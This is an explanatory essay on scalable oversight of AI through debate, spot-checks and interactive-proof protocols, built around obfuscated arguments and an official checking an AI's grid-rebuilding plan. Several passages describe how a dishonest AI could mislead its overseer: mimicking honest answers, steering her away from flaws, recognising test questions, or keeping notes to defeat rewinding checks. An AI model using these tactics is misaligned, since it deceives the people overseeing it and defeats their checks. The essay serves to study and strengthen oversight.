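The honest debater's argument tree for a question about three icebergs had more than 20 nodes, and only one of its branches had reached a leaf. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular node, and would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air. A judge therefore could not have told which side was honest by noticing that one argument was long, complicated and shaky in places.

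### What limited debaters can establish

The theoretical results for debate assumed unlimited computation, which Barnes and Christiano had never expected real systems to have. They had hoped that an AI's concepts would be compact enough to guide it through a huge tree of human-readable steps. But the structure of an obfuscated argument has little to do with those concepts, so the AI may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which branch to take.

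Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computation, people can essentially trust only conclusions that someone could verify with the same amount. In complexity theory terms, debaters limited to polynomial time can establish answers only to questions in the class MA (Merlin-Arthur). These are yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a polynomial-length proof that a randomized checker can verify in polynomial time, with a small chance of error. They acknowledged that this might sound academic, but they thought the limit had caused serious problems in their experiments with people.

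An exchange in the comments, also in *All of John Schulman's Comments + Replies*, illustrates the limit. John Schulman, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that each debater begin by writing a detailed argument in language the judge can understand. The debaters would read each other's arguments and quote short passages from them during the debate. If the honest debater called a passage unsupported, the dishonest one would have to quote the sentences that supported it. The honest debater could then always find a contradiction or an unsupported claim.

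Barnes agreed that this works, but only if the whole argument is short enough to write down. The time it takes grows with the length of the argument, so debaters with polynomial time can only handle problems in the complexity class MA. She still thought Schulman's method was close to how people would run debates in practice. *Debate update* describes an even simpler version for cases where there is enough computation to check every step. Both debaters write out their full arguments, and a model that has learned to imitate a human checker looks through them for flaws.

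These methods require a lot of work from the AI systems but very little from the judge. An AI that could accurately imitate the city official's judgement could make all 2,047 judgements much faster than she could, and would then only need to show her the ones that failed. A tree with 1,024 leaves therefore illustrates the problem but is too small to cause it for AI debaters that can judge each leaf as she would. A tree with 30 levels has more than a billion leaves, and one with 60 levels has more than a billion billion.

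Barnes and Christiano expected debate to be useful for arguments that are too large for an unaided person but still small compared with the computation used in training. They also thought judges could trust a robust argument, one whose conclusion stands unless many of its steps are wrong, because if that many steps were wrong, a random search would soon find one of them. They believed many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind. For those decisions, researchers would have to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, or a reason to trust what a model has learned from its training data without checking it through debate.

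### How strong is the evidence?

The RSA example is good evidence that obfuscated arguments exist, if factoring is as hard as it seems. There is much less evidence that people can produce them on ordinary subjects in a form a judge can't recognise. *Debate update* presents a handful of argument trees about physics problems, all from one team, and does not report how often judges chose the wrong side. The team also found examples in debates without fixed rules, but was less sure that the technique gave dishonest debaters an advantage there, because they already had many other ways to confuse the judge.

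Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can make obfuscated arguments. They had come up with some examples, "eyeballed them" and concluded that somebody who practised could get good at making such arguments. Barnes was pessimistic herself, but she did not think this was enough to convince other people.

A commenter summarized the finding as follows. One expert can generally support a false conclusion with arguments that don't immediately look suspicious and in which an equally competent expert can't find the flaw. The commenter found this surprising, wondered whether it was special to physics, and asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws. The respondent said nobody had tested this systematically, and accepted the summary with the correction that the arguments only need to look unsuspicious to the judge. Another expert may well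 find them suspicious, but that doesn't help if the expert can't explain why. If independent physicists usually found the false step within an hour in such a test, the three physics trees would be much weaker evidence for the finding.

As a remedy, the same commenter proposed that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this kind. But an expert's reasons may again be hard to defend. An experienced physicist may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, but be unable to show a layperson why. Barnes told Filan that she might find an argument about mechanics fishy because arguments from energy are generally simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Judges lack that knowledge of the subject in nearly every debate.

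Others doubted that obfuscated arguments are common. One commenter on *Debate update* thought that most bad arguments in real life come from conflicts between worldviews, whose holders will never agree on which steps are valid. This is more an objection to debate in general than to the 2020 finding, since debate needs a judge who can settle the final claim. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* said that an obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over many leaves. That is easy with prime factors, but it may often be difficult, and perhaps people could learn to tell when it is difficult. A liar might also soon contradict itself, even about knowledge that a model picked up from its training data, which seems hard to check. A reply suggested that weaker forms of obfuscation are common, for instance when somebody asks for the best option and more work would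 uncover a better one. In most such cases, the opponent can win by spending more effort. Factoring is unusual because partial work reveals nothing until somebody finds the prime.

Researchers working on debate theory have nevertheless taken the problem seriously. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes it as a significant vulnerability of debates that work down a tree, because a dishonest debater can break an easy question into sub-questions that may be impossible to answer in practice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls it a major obstacle for earlier theoretical work. Both cite the 2020 write-up. The problem matters for their work even if the physics trees in that write-up are atypical, because a guarantee against every possible dishonest strategy has to cover rare ones too.

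The problem may not require a dishonest debater. A commenter asked Barnes and Christiano how it would affect iterated amplification, a related training method in which a model answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones and combining the answers. According to the reply, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a breakdown that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. A breakdown that leads to a wrong answer can look just like one that leads to a right answer, and sometimes the only way to tell them apart is to work through the entire tree of questions.

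## Does the problem remain when the AI is honest?

An obfuscated argument needs a debater who defends a conclusion it knows to be false, which an honest AI won't do. Whether honesty solves the problem depends on what the AI believes about its own plan. The AI may know that the plan is bad, correctly believe that it is good, or mistakenly believe that it is good. Barnes and Christiano did not work through these cases for an honest AI, but their definitions make it possible to do so.

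### The AI knows that the plan is bad

Suppose the city official asks an honest AI for the strongest case for a rebuilding plan, and the AI writes one even though it knows the plan will fail. If she then asks, "Do you believe this plan will work?", the AI will say no, and she can reject the plan without finding the false claim among the 1,024.

In the physics debates, the honest debater also told the judge that the conclusion was false, but the judge couldn't rely on this because the other debater said the opposite. The official can rely on what her AI tells her because she knows it doesn't lie. The AI may still be unable to tell her which claim is false, but she needs to know that only if she wants to repair the plan.

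*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models an AI that uses learned rules of thumb to answer questions with yes, no or "I don't know". In the worst case, the rules give "I don't know" for every step of an argument. A dishonest debater writes definite answers anyway, so that exactly one is wrong and neither debater knows which. An honest AI would instead write "I don't know" at each step, and the official would see that the plan rests on guesses.

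### The AI believes in the plan

One of the plan's 1,024 claims is a transformer's rating, which the AI took from the manufacturer's data sheet. Two cities could differ only in whether that data sheet is correct. In one, it is correct and the plan will work, while in the other it contains a misprint, the transformer is too small, and the plan will fail. The AI has read the same documents in both cities, so it has the same beliefs and gives the official the same answers, including that it is 95% confident, where the plan is weak, and that the rating comes from the data sheet. If she relies only on these answers, she must reach the same verdict in both cities, and it will be wrong in one of them.

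As with the flood map, more questions help only if they lead her to evidence from outside the AI. Almost every claim she checks will be true in both cities, as in an obfuscated argument. The AI is no longer deceiving her, but its error is still undetected.

Many mistakes are easier to find than this one. If the AI added up electrical loads incorrectly, it may notice when she asks it to add them again. The two-cities example applies only to mistakes that the AI would not correct however long it thought about her questions. It proves that such mistakes are possible, but not that they are common.

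Nobody designed a sincere mistake to be hard to find, so it may be easier to locate than the error in an obfuscated argument. But nobody knows the mistake is there, whereas in the debates the honest debater could at least warn the judge that the conclusion was false.

An honest AI might also produce something like an obfuscated argument by accident. Barnes and Christiano's general recipe for making one is to pick a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, use it to support the answer, and repeat. An AI that had already settled on a plan for the grid could do much the same in good faith while looking for claims to support it. This is a conjecture, since the recipe describes what a dishonest debater does on purpose.

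### What if the official is not sure that the AI is honest?

A dishonest AI that wants the official's approval will also say that it believes in the plan, that it is 95% confident and, if she asks, that it is honest. Suppose she starts out 90% sure that her AI is honest, and a dishonest one would give the same answers. An answer that is equally likely from either AI is no evidence of which one she has, so after a hundred questions she should still be 90% sure. If an honest AI's plans work 95% of the time and a dishonest AI's plans may never work, she can count on only about an 86% chance of success (0.9 × 0.95).

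The questions that save an evaluator the most time with an honest AI are the least useful for testing whether it is honest. Asking "What would I object to?" or "Which half of the plan is weaker?" saves time because she trusts the answers. A dishonest AI could leave out the worst objection or send her to the half of the plan without the flaw. If she treated its helpful-sounding answers as evidence of honesty, she would be assuming what she wanted to test.

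A human evaluator can learn something by asking questions whose answers she can check. But she can use those answers to judge the AI's other answers only if the AI can't tell which questions she can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes this difficulty in a proposed test for debaters who claim to know whether a large number has a prime factor in a certain range. The opponent multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the debater about the product. The opponent knows the right answer, so it can catch a bluff. But if the test numbers differ from the numbers in the debate, the copy may recognise the test and truthfully say that it doesn't know.

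Training doesn't guarantee honesty. Barnes and Christiano point out that when people don't know the right answer, they are likely to reward an AI for saying what sounds plausible to them rather than what it believes. Debate is meant to make honesty the winning strategy on tasks that people can't check, so its rules can't assume that the debaters are already honest.

### What does 99.9% confidence in every claim add up to?

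Even if the official knows her AI is honest and calibrated, she can draw the wrong conclusion from its answers. Suppose it is 99.9% sure of each of the 1,024 claims, and the plan needs all of them to be true. If the errors are independent, the chance that every claim is true is 0.999^1,024, or about 36%. If the AI is also 99.9% sure of each of the 1,023 connections between claims, the chance that the whole argument is sound falls to about 13%. For a 95% chance that all 1,024 claims are true, the AI would have to be about 99.995% sure of each one, or wrong about one claim in 20,000.

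An official who asked about the claims one at a time would therefore hear 1,024 reassuring and accurate answers about a plan that probably contains an error. She would be wrong to assume that the plan is about as reliable as each claim in it.

The 36% depends on the errors being independent. The table shows how much the result can change while each claim remains 99.9% likely to be true.

| How the errors are related | Chance that all 1,024 claims are true |
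|---|---|
| The claims are either all true or all false | 99.9% |
| The claims come from 32 documents, and each document makes its 32 claims all true or all false | 97% |
| The errors are independent | 36% |
| Exactly one claim is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them | 0% |

The last row is the obfuscated argument built from formal logic. Each of its leaves has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true, but the whole argument is certainly unsound. In all four situations, an honest AI would tell the official that each leaf is 99.9% likely to be true, so she can't tell the situations apart by asking about leaves.

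In practice, errors often come in clusters. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a long series of actions. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. At the same overall error rate, work with clustered errors will have more long stretches without any.

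In Barnes and Christiano's debates, an honest debater might know that claims A and B can't both be true, but not which one is false. Giving each a 50% chance would not tell the judge that they conflict. Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters answer each question on the assumption that the opponent's earlier answers were right. The honest debater could then give A a 50% chance, and B a 0% chance if A is true.

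The official can use the same method. If the AI gives the capacity claims an 80% chance of all being true, and the claims about the building sequence a 90% chance if the capacity claims are true, then the whole plan has a 72% chance of being right. This calculation does not assume that the two sets of claims are independent. The official could more quickly ask for the AI's confidence in the whole plan, because an honest AI will account for what it knows about how the errors are related.

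She can learn more by comparing that answer with the answers about single claims. If the AI is 99.9% sure of each claim and 95% sure of the plan, she should ask why the second figure is so far above 36%. The AI might reply that many claims rely on the same few documents, or that the plan would still work if several claims were false. It might also say that it is confident mainly because similar plans worked in forty other cities. In that case, checking the 1,024 claims won't test its main reason for believing in the plan.

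Even with an accurate estimate of the chance that a whole plan is sound, the evaluator still doesn't know where the errors are. If the AI gives every plan of this size a 36% chance of being sound, she can reject them all, including the 36 in 100 that are sound. To do better, she needs a way to find the errors.

### When can ten questions find the error?

Suppose the AI gives a plan a 70% chance of being sound. When the official asks about each half, it gives the capacity claims 99% and the sequence claims 71%. She then asks about the two parts of the sequence half and continues with the part the AI rates lower. After ten such questions she reaches a single claim, which she can check herself. The same method would need 30 questions for a plan with more than a billion claims.

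If the AI's doubts are spread evenly, it gives each half a probability of about 84%, and this rises with each split to about 99.97% for each leaf. The AI tells the official everything it knows, but because it doesn't know where the weakness is, it has no reason to prefer one side at any branching point. After ten questions, she reaches a claim that is no more doubtful than the others.

Most real cases are probably in between. If the AI picks the half with the error 90% of the time at each branching point, ten questions will lead to the error about 35% of the time. At 80%, this falls to about 11%, and with random choices it is 1 in 1,024. Even an AI that usually picks the right half will therefore often lead the official to a sound claim instead of the error.

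An AI that relies on an outdated flood map does worse than chance at helping a human evaluator find errors, because its answers lead her away from the claims it is confident about.

### Reasons that do not fit into steps

The ten questions also assume that the argument tree contains the AI's reasons for believing in the plan. But when an expert's belief rests on concepts and experience that a layperson lacks, an argument the layperson can follow is a reconstruction, and it may have little to do with how the expert formed the belief.

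Barnes and Christiano warned that the expert may not be able to check this reconstruction. An AI might recognise a dangerous switchgear layout from past fault records. To give the official steps she can judge, it might have to derive the danger from physics and maintenance schedules in hundreds of claims. It may be much better at recognising the layout than at finding a mistake in that derivation. The layout could still be dangerous if the official finds a false step, and finding none would not test the pattern the AI relied on. She can ask whether the argument is its real reason, and an honest AI that knows the answer will tell her.

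The explanation may also be too long to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that a person could in principle follow any computation an AI performs, if someone broke it into small enough steps. The number of steps would grow only polynomially with the length of the AI's computation, but it can still be far too large. If it grew as the square, a million steps for the AI would become a trillion for a person.

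In the original problem, a debater may be unable to convince the judge that any flaw would have been found. Honesty does help with this part. The official can ask, "If there were an error in this part, would you have found it?" An honest AI that believes so will say yes, and she has no reason to suspect a bluff. She only has to worry that it overestimates its ability.

### Recognising a bad answer without explaining it

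An AI may be able to detect a flaw without being able to describe it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) looked for this gap in language models at OpenAI. They trained each model to summarise some aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, and write a criticism of it. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the setting was a video game. Because the same model learned all three tasks, any knowledge it used for one should have been available for the others.

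To compare a model's ability to judge answers with its ability to criticise them, the team had it write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. One used the model's own judgement of whether each answer had flaws. The other used people's ratings of how serious the model's written criticisms were. If choosing by the model's judgements gave better answers than choosing by its criticisms, the model seemed to recognise flaws it did not put into words.

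Saunders and colleagues found a gap between how well models judged answers and how well they pointed out flaws in them, both for summaries and for a kind of logic puzzle. For addition and a reading-comprehension task, the models' criticisms did better than their judgments. The gap for summaries was about the same size in larger and smaller models. The researchers cautioned that a model might judge a summary by recognising the style of a careless writer, which would not be a flaw it could point out. These models are now four years old, so the results show that such a gap can exist, but not how large it is today.

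Conversely, a model can find where an error might be but fail to determine whether there is one. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026), 15 models judged pairs of clinical notes in which only one note contained an error. The models often marked both notes as wrong. On one set of notes, they pointed to the relevant sentence in both versions in 38% of these cases on average. That could still help an official who can check the sentence herself, whereas a model that detects a flaw without locating it can give her a reason to delay approval but nothing to check.

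### Are current models calibrated about their own work?

On short questions, the best models' stated confidence matches their accuracy fairly well. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones from the same generation, and more reasoning effort generally helped. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 12 to 13 percentage points for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on proof tasks. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

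Results are worse for longer work, where two studies found that models succeeded much less often than they expected. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. Another copy of the same model then inspected each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct, much as the official might ask a fresh copy of her AI about its plan. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on unsolved geometry problems and had it estimate its chance of solving each one before trying.

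| Model | What it estimated | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Whether its finished code was correct | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Whether its finished code was correct | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Whether its finished code was correct | 61% | 27% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Whether it would solve an open problem | 62% | 10% |

The geometry result probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, which favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. It was also predicting future success rather than judging finished work. But its errors would still matter to the official, because it repeatedly mistook a plausible way of simplifying a problem for a full proof.

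A model whose percentages are wrong can still rank its answers usefully by how likely they are to be correct. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and only 5 of the other 70. An official should ignore these percentages but could use the ranking to decide what to check first. In the programming study, even the ranking was poor. When Kaddour and colleagues compared a correct solution with an incorrect one, the model gave the correct one a higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

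The models became less overconfident when they were asked to find bugs before estimating the chance that a solution was correct. In one case, a reviewer asked to judge a small change gave it an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer asked to look for problems noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the change a 25% chance. The change failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, asking for bugs first lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, so the model got no better at telling them apart.

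Working longer on a problem can also make a model overconfident. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error on logic problems rose from 0.34 before it solved them to 0.47 afterwards. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on questions about a collection of financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered every question that needed two linked look-ups, but only two-thirds of those that needed five. Sánchez also writes that models state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. The test had only seven questions of the longest kind, and some of its conclusions depended on how the answers were graded.

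Training can improve an AI's estimates of its chance of success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent for accurately predicting whether it would complete household tasks in a text-based game. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, mostly because it learned to recognise which tasks it was likely to fail. The agent was much worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. An AI with this kind of calibration could tell the official that plans for rebuilding a grid often fail, but not whether this plan has gone wrong.

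### Can current models find their own mistakes?

Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in long agent runs, then asked six models to find it. The best model found the marked step in 32% of computer-use runs and 27% of software-engineering runs. This was much better than chance, since an average run had around 30 steps and guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. The models' accuracy fell as runs became longer. They were better at judging whether a run had failed, though every model was biased towards either false alarms or missed failures. In 38.5% of runs with a mistake, the agent that carried out the run never detected it.

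This test is stricter than the official needs, since an AI that named only the half of a plan containing the mistake would still help her. Such scores can also be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a set of tasks on which always naming the last step is right 96% of the time. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) explains that a checker may pick the step where an error becomes visible instead of the earlier step that caused it. Still, Rahman and colleagues trained a much smaller model to find mistakes, and it did better than all six, so higher scores are possible.

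Evidence from a newer model is more encouraging. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra marked errors in reasoning written by other models, not its own, and a second OpenAI model confirmed 42 of 48 as real. This check used an AI rather than human judges, and it didn't require the marked step to be the first mistake.

Models often overlook errors in their own output that they catch when someone else appears to have made them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives a rate of 41.4% for such failures in Claude Sonnet 4, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an average of 64.5% for 14 openly available models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced that average by 89.3%, so the models could correct themselves but did not do so without the added word. The official might therefore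 get better results by giving the plan to a fresh copy of her AI as somebody else's work.

She could also ask for the argument in separate steps. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found that models located the first error in their own reasoning more reliably when they had written it one complete thought at a time. In the main experiment, the problems were short and an outside source had already told the models that their answer was wrong. The official usually has no outside source to tell her that. When the models had to decide for themselves whether an answer was wrong, their results still improved, but unreliable checking became the main obstacle.

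No single way of asking is likely to find every error. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had models judge AI-written proofs of olympiad problems. The best model averaged about 88% accuracy, weighting correct and incorrect proofs equally, but results changed considerably with the instructions. A smaller model sometimes supplied a missing justification itself and then accepted the proof. One useful instruction made use of this by asking the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial. The strictest single instruction found 108 of 140 errors, while a set of 12 instructions found nearly all of them. Some of these instructions also led the model to reject many correct proofs, so an official who asked in 12 ways would have more false alarms to investigate.

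Asking about each step is least likely to help when the plan's error is an omission. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), omissions were the hardest kind of error for both people and models to detect. If the grid plan overlooks transformer deliveries, all 1,024 of its claims can still be true, so the AI has no false claim to point to.

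## How many spot-checks does it take to find a hidden flaw?

When the AI's answers don't lead the official to the weak part of a plan, she can still check a random sample of claims herself. What she learns from this depends mostly on how many of the claims are false.

Suppose a plan has N claims, k of them are false, and she checks m different claims chosen at random. The first claim she picks is true with probability (N − k)/N. If it is true, N − k − 1 of the remaining N − 1 claims are also true, so the second is true with probability (N − k − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. To get the chance that she misses every false claim, she multiplies m of these fractions:

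(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)

With only one false claim, the expression simplifies to (N − m)/N, so her chance of finding the flaw is m/N. In the grid plan, 50 checks would find a single false claim 4.9% of the time (50/1,024). For a 95% chance, she would have to check 973 of the 1,024 claims.

| False claims among 1,024 | Chance that 50 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
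|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 973 |
| 10 | 40% | 264 |
| 102 (about a tenth) | 99.5% | 29 |

In a very large plan, the number of spot-checks needed to find a false claim depends only on the share of claims that are false. If that share is ε, m random checks miss every false claim with probability (1 − ε)^m, so a 95% chance of finding one takes about 3/ε checks. For a plan with a billion claims, a tenth of them false, that is 29 checks. But if just one of the billion is false, 50 checks have about a 1 in 20 million chance of finding it.

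These figures assume that she recognises a false claim when she checks it. If she overlooks one in five, she needs about 36 checks instead of 29. As long as she picks claims at random instead of reading 50 in a row, the figures are the same whether the false claims are spread out or close together.

A sample with no errors can also be weak evidence that a plan is sound. Suppose she starts out thinking the plan is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one false claim. Fifty checks that find no error lower the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 49%. If a flawed plan would instead have a tenth of its claims false, the same 50 checks would lower the chance to about 0.5%. Spot-checks therefore work when a false conclusion requires many false steps. In an obfuscated argument, a few false steps are enough, and the same is true of an honest plan that depends on every claim.

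### Questioning one untrusted source

Cleverer questions might do better than random checks. Computer scientists have studied a version of this idea, called interactive proofs, since 1985. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover, however powerful, may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

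Suppose the AI says that two power cables are different types, although they look identical to the official. She can toss a coin behind a screen to decide whether to swap the cables, then ask the AI which is which. If the cables were identical, the AI could only guess, and it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten such questions right. Ten correct answers would give her good evidence that the cables differ, although she still couldn't tell them apart.

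The classical theorem about questioning a single prover, which covers every problem in PSPACE, uses random questions in a more elaborate way. The verifier translates the computation into polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication, and asks the prover for their values at random points, most of which don't correspond to any step of the original computation. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. One false step therefore changes the values almost everywhere, so a random spot-check is very likely to expose it.

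The translation doesn't work for human judgements, because they have no formula. Researchers model such a judgement as an oracle, a function that returns answers but whose inner workings nobody can see. A database or a laboratory test can also be an oracle. The verifier can query the oracle about real cases, but the oracle has no values at the extra points that the algebra uses.

A theorem relativizes if it still holds no matter which oracle the computation can consult. The classical theorem does not relativize. Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) note in *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* that Fortnow and Sipser found an oracle for which it fails even for the class coNP. This class contains claims that a single counterexample would refute, such as the claim that no combination of switch settings will overload the network. The original theorem about debate does relativize, but it requires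 a second AI.

### Robust computations

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) asked what a verifier can achieve with one AI and an oracle. One of their examples is an AI that writes long legal contracts. A person would have to judge every passage to know whether a contract is right, which is far too much work for a single piece of training feedback. They looked for a procedure in which the verifier needs only a few of those judgements and doesn't have to assume that the AI is truthful.

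They found one for robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a share ε of the oracle's answers change, no matter which ones. If the grid plan's verdict were 0.1-robust, reversing any 102 of the 1,024 answers would not change it.

When later questions depend on earlier answers, the definition must count only the answers that were themselves reversed. Suppose one reversed answer about flooding moves the substation to another site and brings in fifty new questions about that site. If the oracle answers all fifty correctly, this counts as one changed answer, not fifty-one. A plan is therefore not robust if a single early judgement determines everything after it, however many answers the plan contains.

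If a robust computation gives a wrong output, more than a share ε of the answers behind it must be wrong, and random checks will soon hit one of them. In the simplest of Chen and colleagues' protocols for this setting, the AI and the verifier proceed as follows:

- The AI carries out the whole computation and records every question it put to the oracle, together with the answer.
- It commits to this record by sending the verifier a short code. To make the code it uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same string. The AI hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string is left.
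- It gives a cryptographic proof that it knows a record matching the code, and that the ordinary steps of the computation lead from the recorded answers to the claimed output.
- The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The AI reveals them, with the intermediate strings that connect each one to the code, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

If more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong, the chance that 2/ε spot-checks find no wrong answer is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 1/e², or about 13.5%. For ε = 0.1, this means 20 human judgements instead of 1,024, and nine more reduce the chance of finding no wrong answer to under 5%.

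The AI has to commit to its argument before it learns which entries the verifier will check. Otherwise a dishonest AI could get those entries right and make up the rest. An honest AI wouldn't do this, and if the official already holds the finished plan, that document is the commitment. Committing matters more when the argument is too long to hand over and the AI writes out each part on request. Even an honest AI might then produce a slightly different argument each time, so her checks would not all apply to the same version.

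Chen and colleagues also give protocols that need no cryptographic assumptions and stay secure against an AI with unlimited computing power. These require more resources, because the number of human judgements grows with the number of stages at which questions depend on earlier answers, and the verifier's computing time grows with the size of the computation.

The method in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) needs about 1/ε judgements and no cryptography. It uses saved copies of the AI, much as cross-examination does in debate. Before each question, the verifier restores the AI to its state just after it worked out all its answers, so no answer can depend on the other questions. In a small test, the oracle was a program that recognises handwritten digits from six pixels. The verifier asked it a median of about 76 questions, although the largest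 computation contained 2^26 (about 67 million). Checking was faster than repeating the computation only when the computation contained more than about seven million questions. The guarantee fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere that restoring it doesn't erase.

All of these protocols assume the verifier knows which computation she wants the AI to perform and only lacks the time to do it herself. The open problems that Chen and colleagues list include tasks that people cannot even describe. The official is partly in that position, since she may not notice that a plan leaves out the transformer deliveries.

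### When every answer counts

Random checks fail on a plan with a single fatal flaw. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that for some computations, no other way of questioning the AI works well either. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) describes the result as showing that a verifier that consults the oracle far less often than the computation does cannot be reliable on all computations. Follow-up questions to the AI don't help, and neither does assuming that a cheating AI has limited computing power.

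*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) illustrates the hard case with a drug. An AI claims to have a molecule that passes every laboratory test on a long list. The results behave like independent coin tosses, so passing some tests gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 1,024 tests and the molecule fails just one.

In Goldwasser and Kalai's account, a dishonest AI only has to treat the failed test as a pass and otherwise follow the honest procedure to get the molecule accepted. Everything else it says is correct and consistent. The verifier can expose the error only by repeating that one test, and if she repeats 50 of the tests, she will miss it 95% of the time.

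An honest AI that believed the molecule had passed every test would behave exactly the same way. Because the cheating in the proof imitates an honest mistake, the limit also applies to an honest AI that has no doubt about any of the results.

The theorem is about the worst case, and flaws in real plans are often easier to find. A wrong transformer rating may be inconsistent with the price, the weight or the load calculation, so an engineer who checks one of these may notice that something else is wrong. The coin-toss tests contain no such connections. The theorem doesn't show that the official's plan needs 973 checks, but it does show that no general method of questioning can replace looking for connections specific to the grid.

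Chiesa and colleagues describe three ways around the result: a robust computation, an honest opponent, and signed answers. With signed answers, the laboratory digitally signs each result, and the AI proves that its conclusion follows from signed results only. The verifier then doesn't have to repeat any tests, even if the conclusion depends on every one, but somebody still has to perform and sign all 1,024. Signatures are therefore most useful when the answers already exist or several people need to check the same conclusion. They also show only who gave an answer, so a manufacturer's signature on a data sheet is valid even if the sheet contains a misprint.

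Chen and colleagues can also drop the requirement that the computation be robust if the oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial, because the algebra behind the classical theorem then works again. The AI commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point, has the AI reveal the values of both polynomials there, and sends the question value to the oracle to check the answer value. If even one committed answer is wrong, the AI's answer polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere, so this one query will almost certainly expose the error.

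Any database of yes-or-no entries can be extended into such a polynomial, and a computer can calculate its values at points that match no real entry. The official can't extend her own judgement in this way. She can say whether a site looks dry and whether a crew schedule looks realistic, but she has nothing to judge at a point that a formula places between the two. Chen and colleagues regard the protocol as a first step towards oracles simple enough for a machine learning model to learn.

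### Can redundancy make a plan robust?

Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume that computations based on human judgement are robust. People make mistakes, so a verdict that changes when a few of their answers change would not mean much. The researchers conjecture that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, for instance by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave open how to turn this idea into a theory and which realistic tasks would qualify.

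Taking a majority vote on each claim does not make an all-or-nothing plan robust in their sense. Suppose the official gets three answers about each of the 1,024 claims, or 3,072 in all. The definition allows wrong answers to be placed where they do the most harm, so two wrong answers about the same claim are enough to reverse the verdict. That is one answer in 1,536, compared with one in 1,024 when she had a single answer per claim. If she checks individual answers at random, she now needs 2,385 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two. With more answers per claim, the share needed to reverse the verdict falls towards one in 2,048.

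Honest mistakes needn't gather like that. If each answer is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, voting works well:

| Answers per claim | Chance that the majority is wrong | Expected wrong verdicts among 1,024 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 51 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 7 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.2 |
| 7 | 0.02% | 0.2 |

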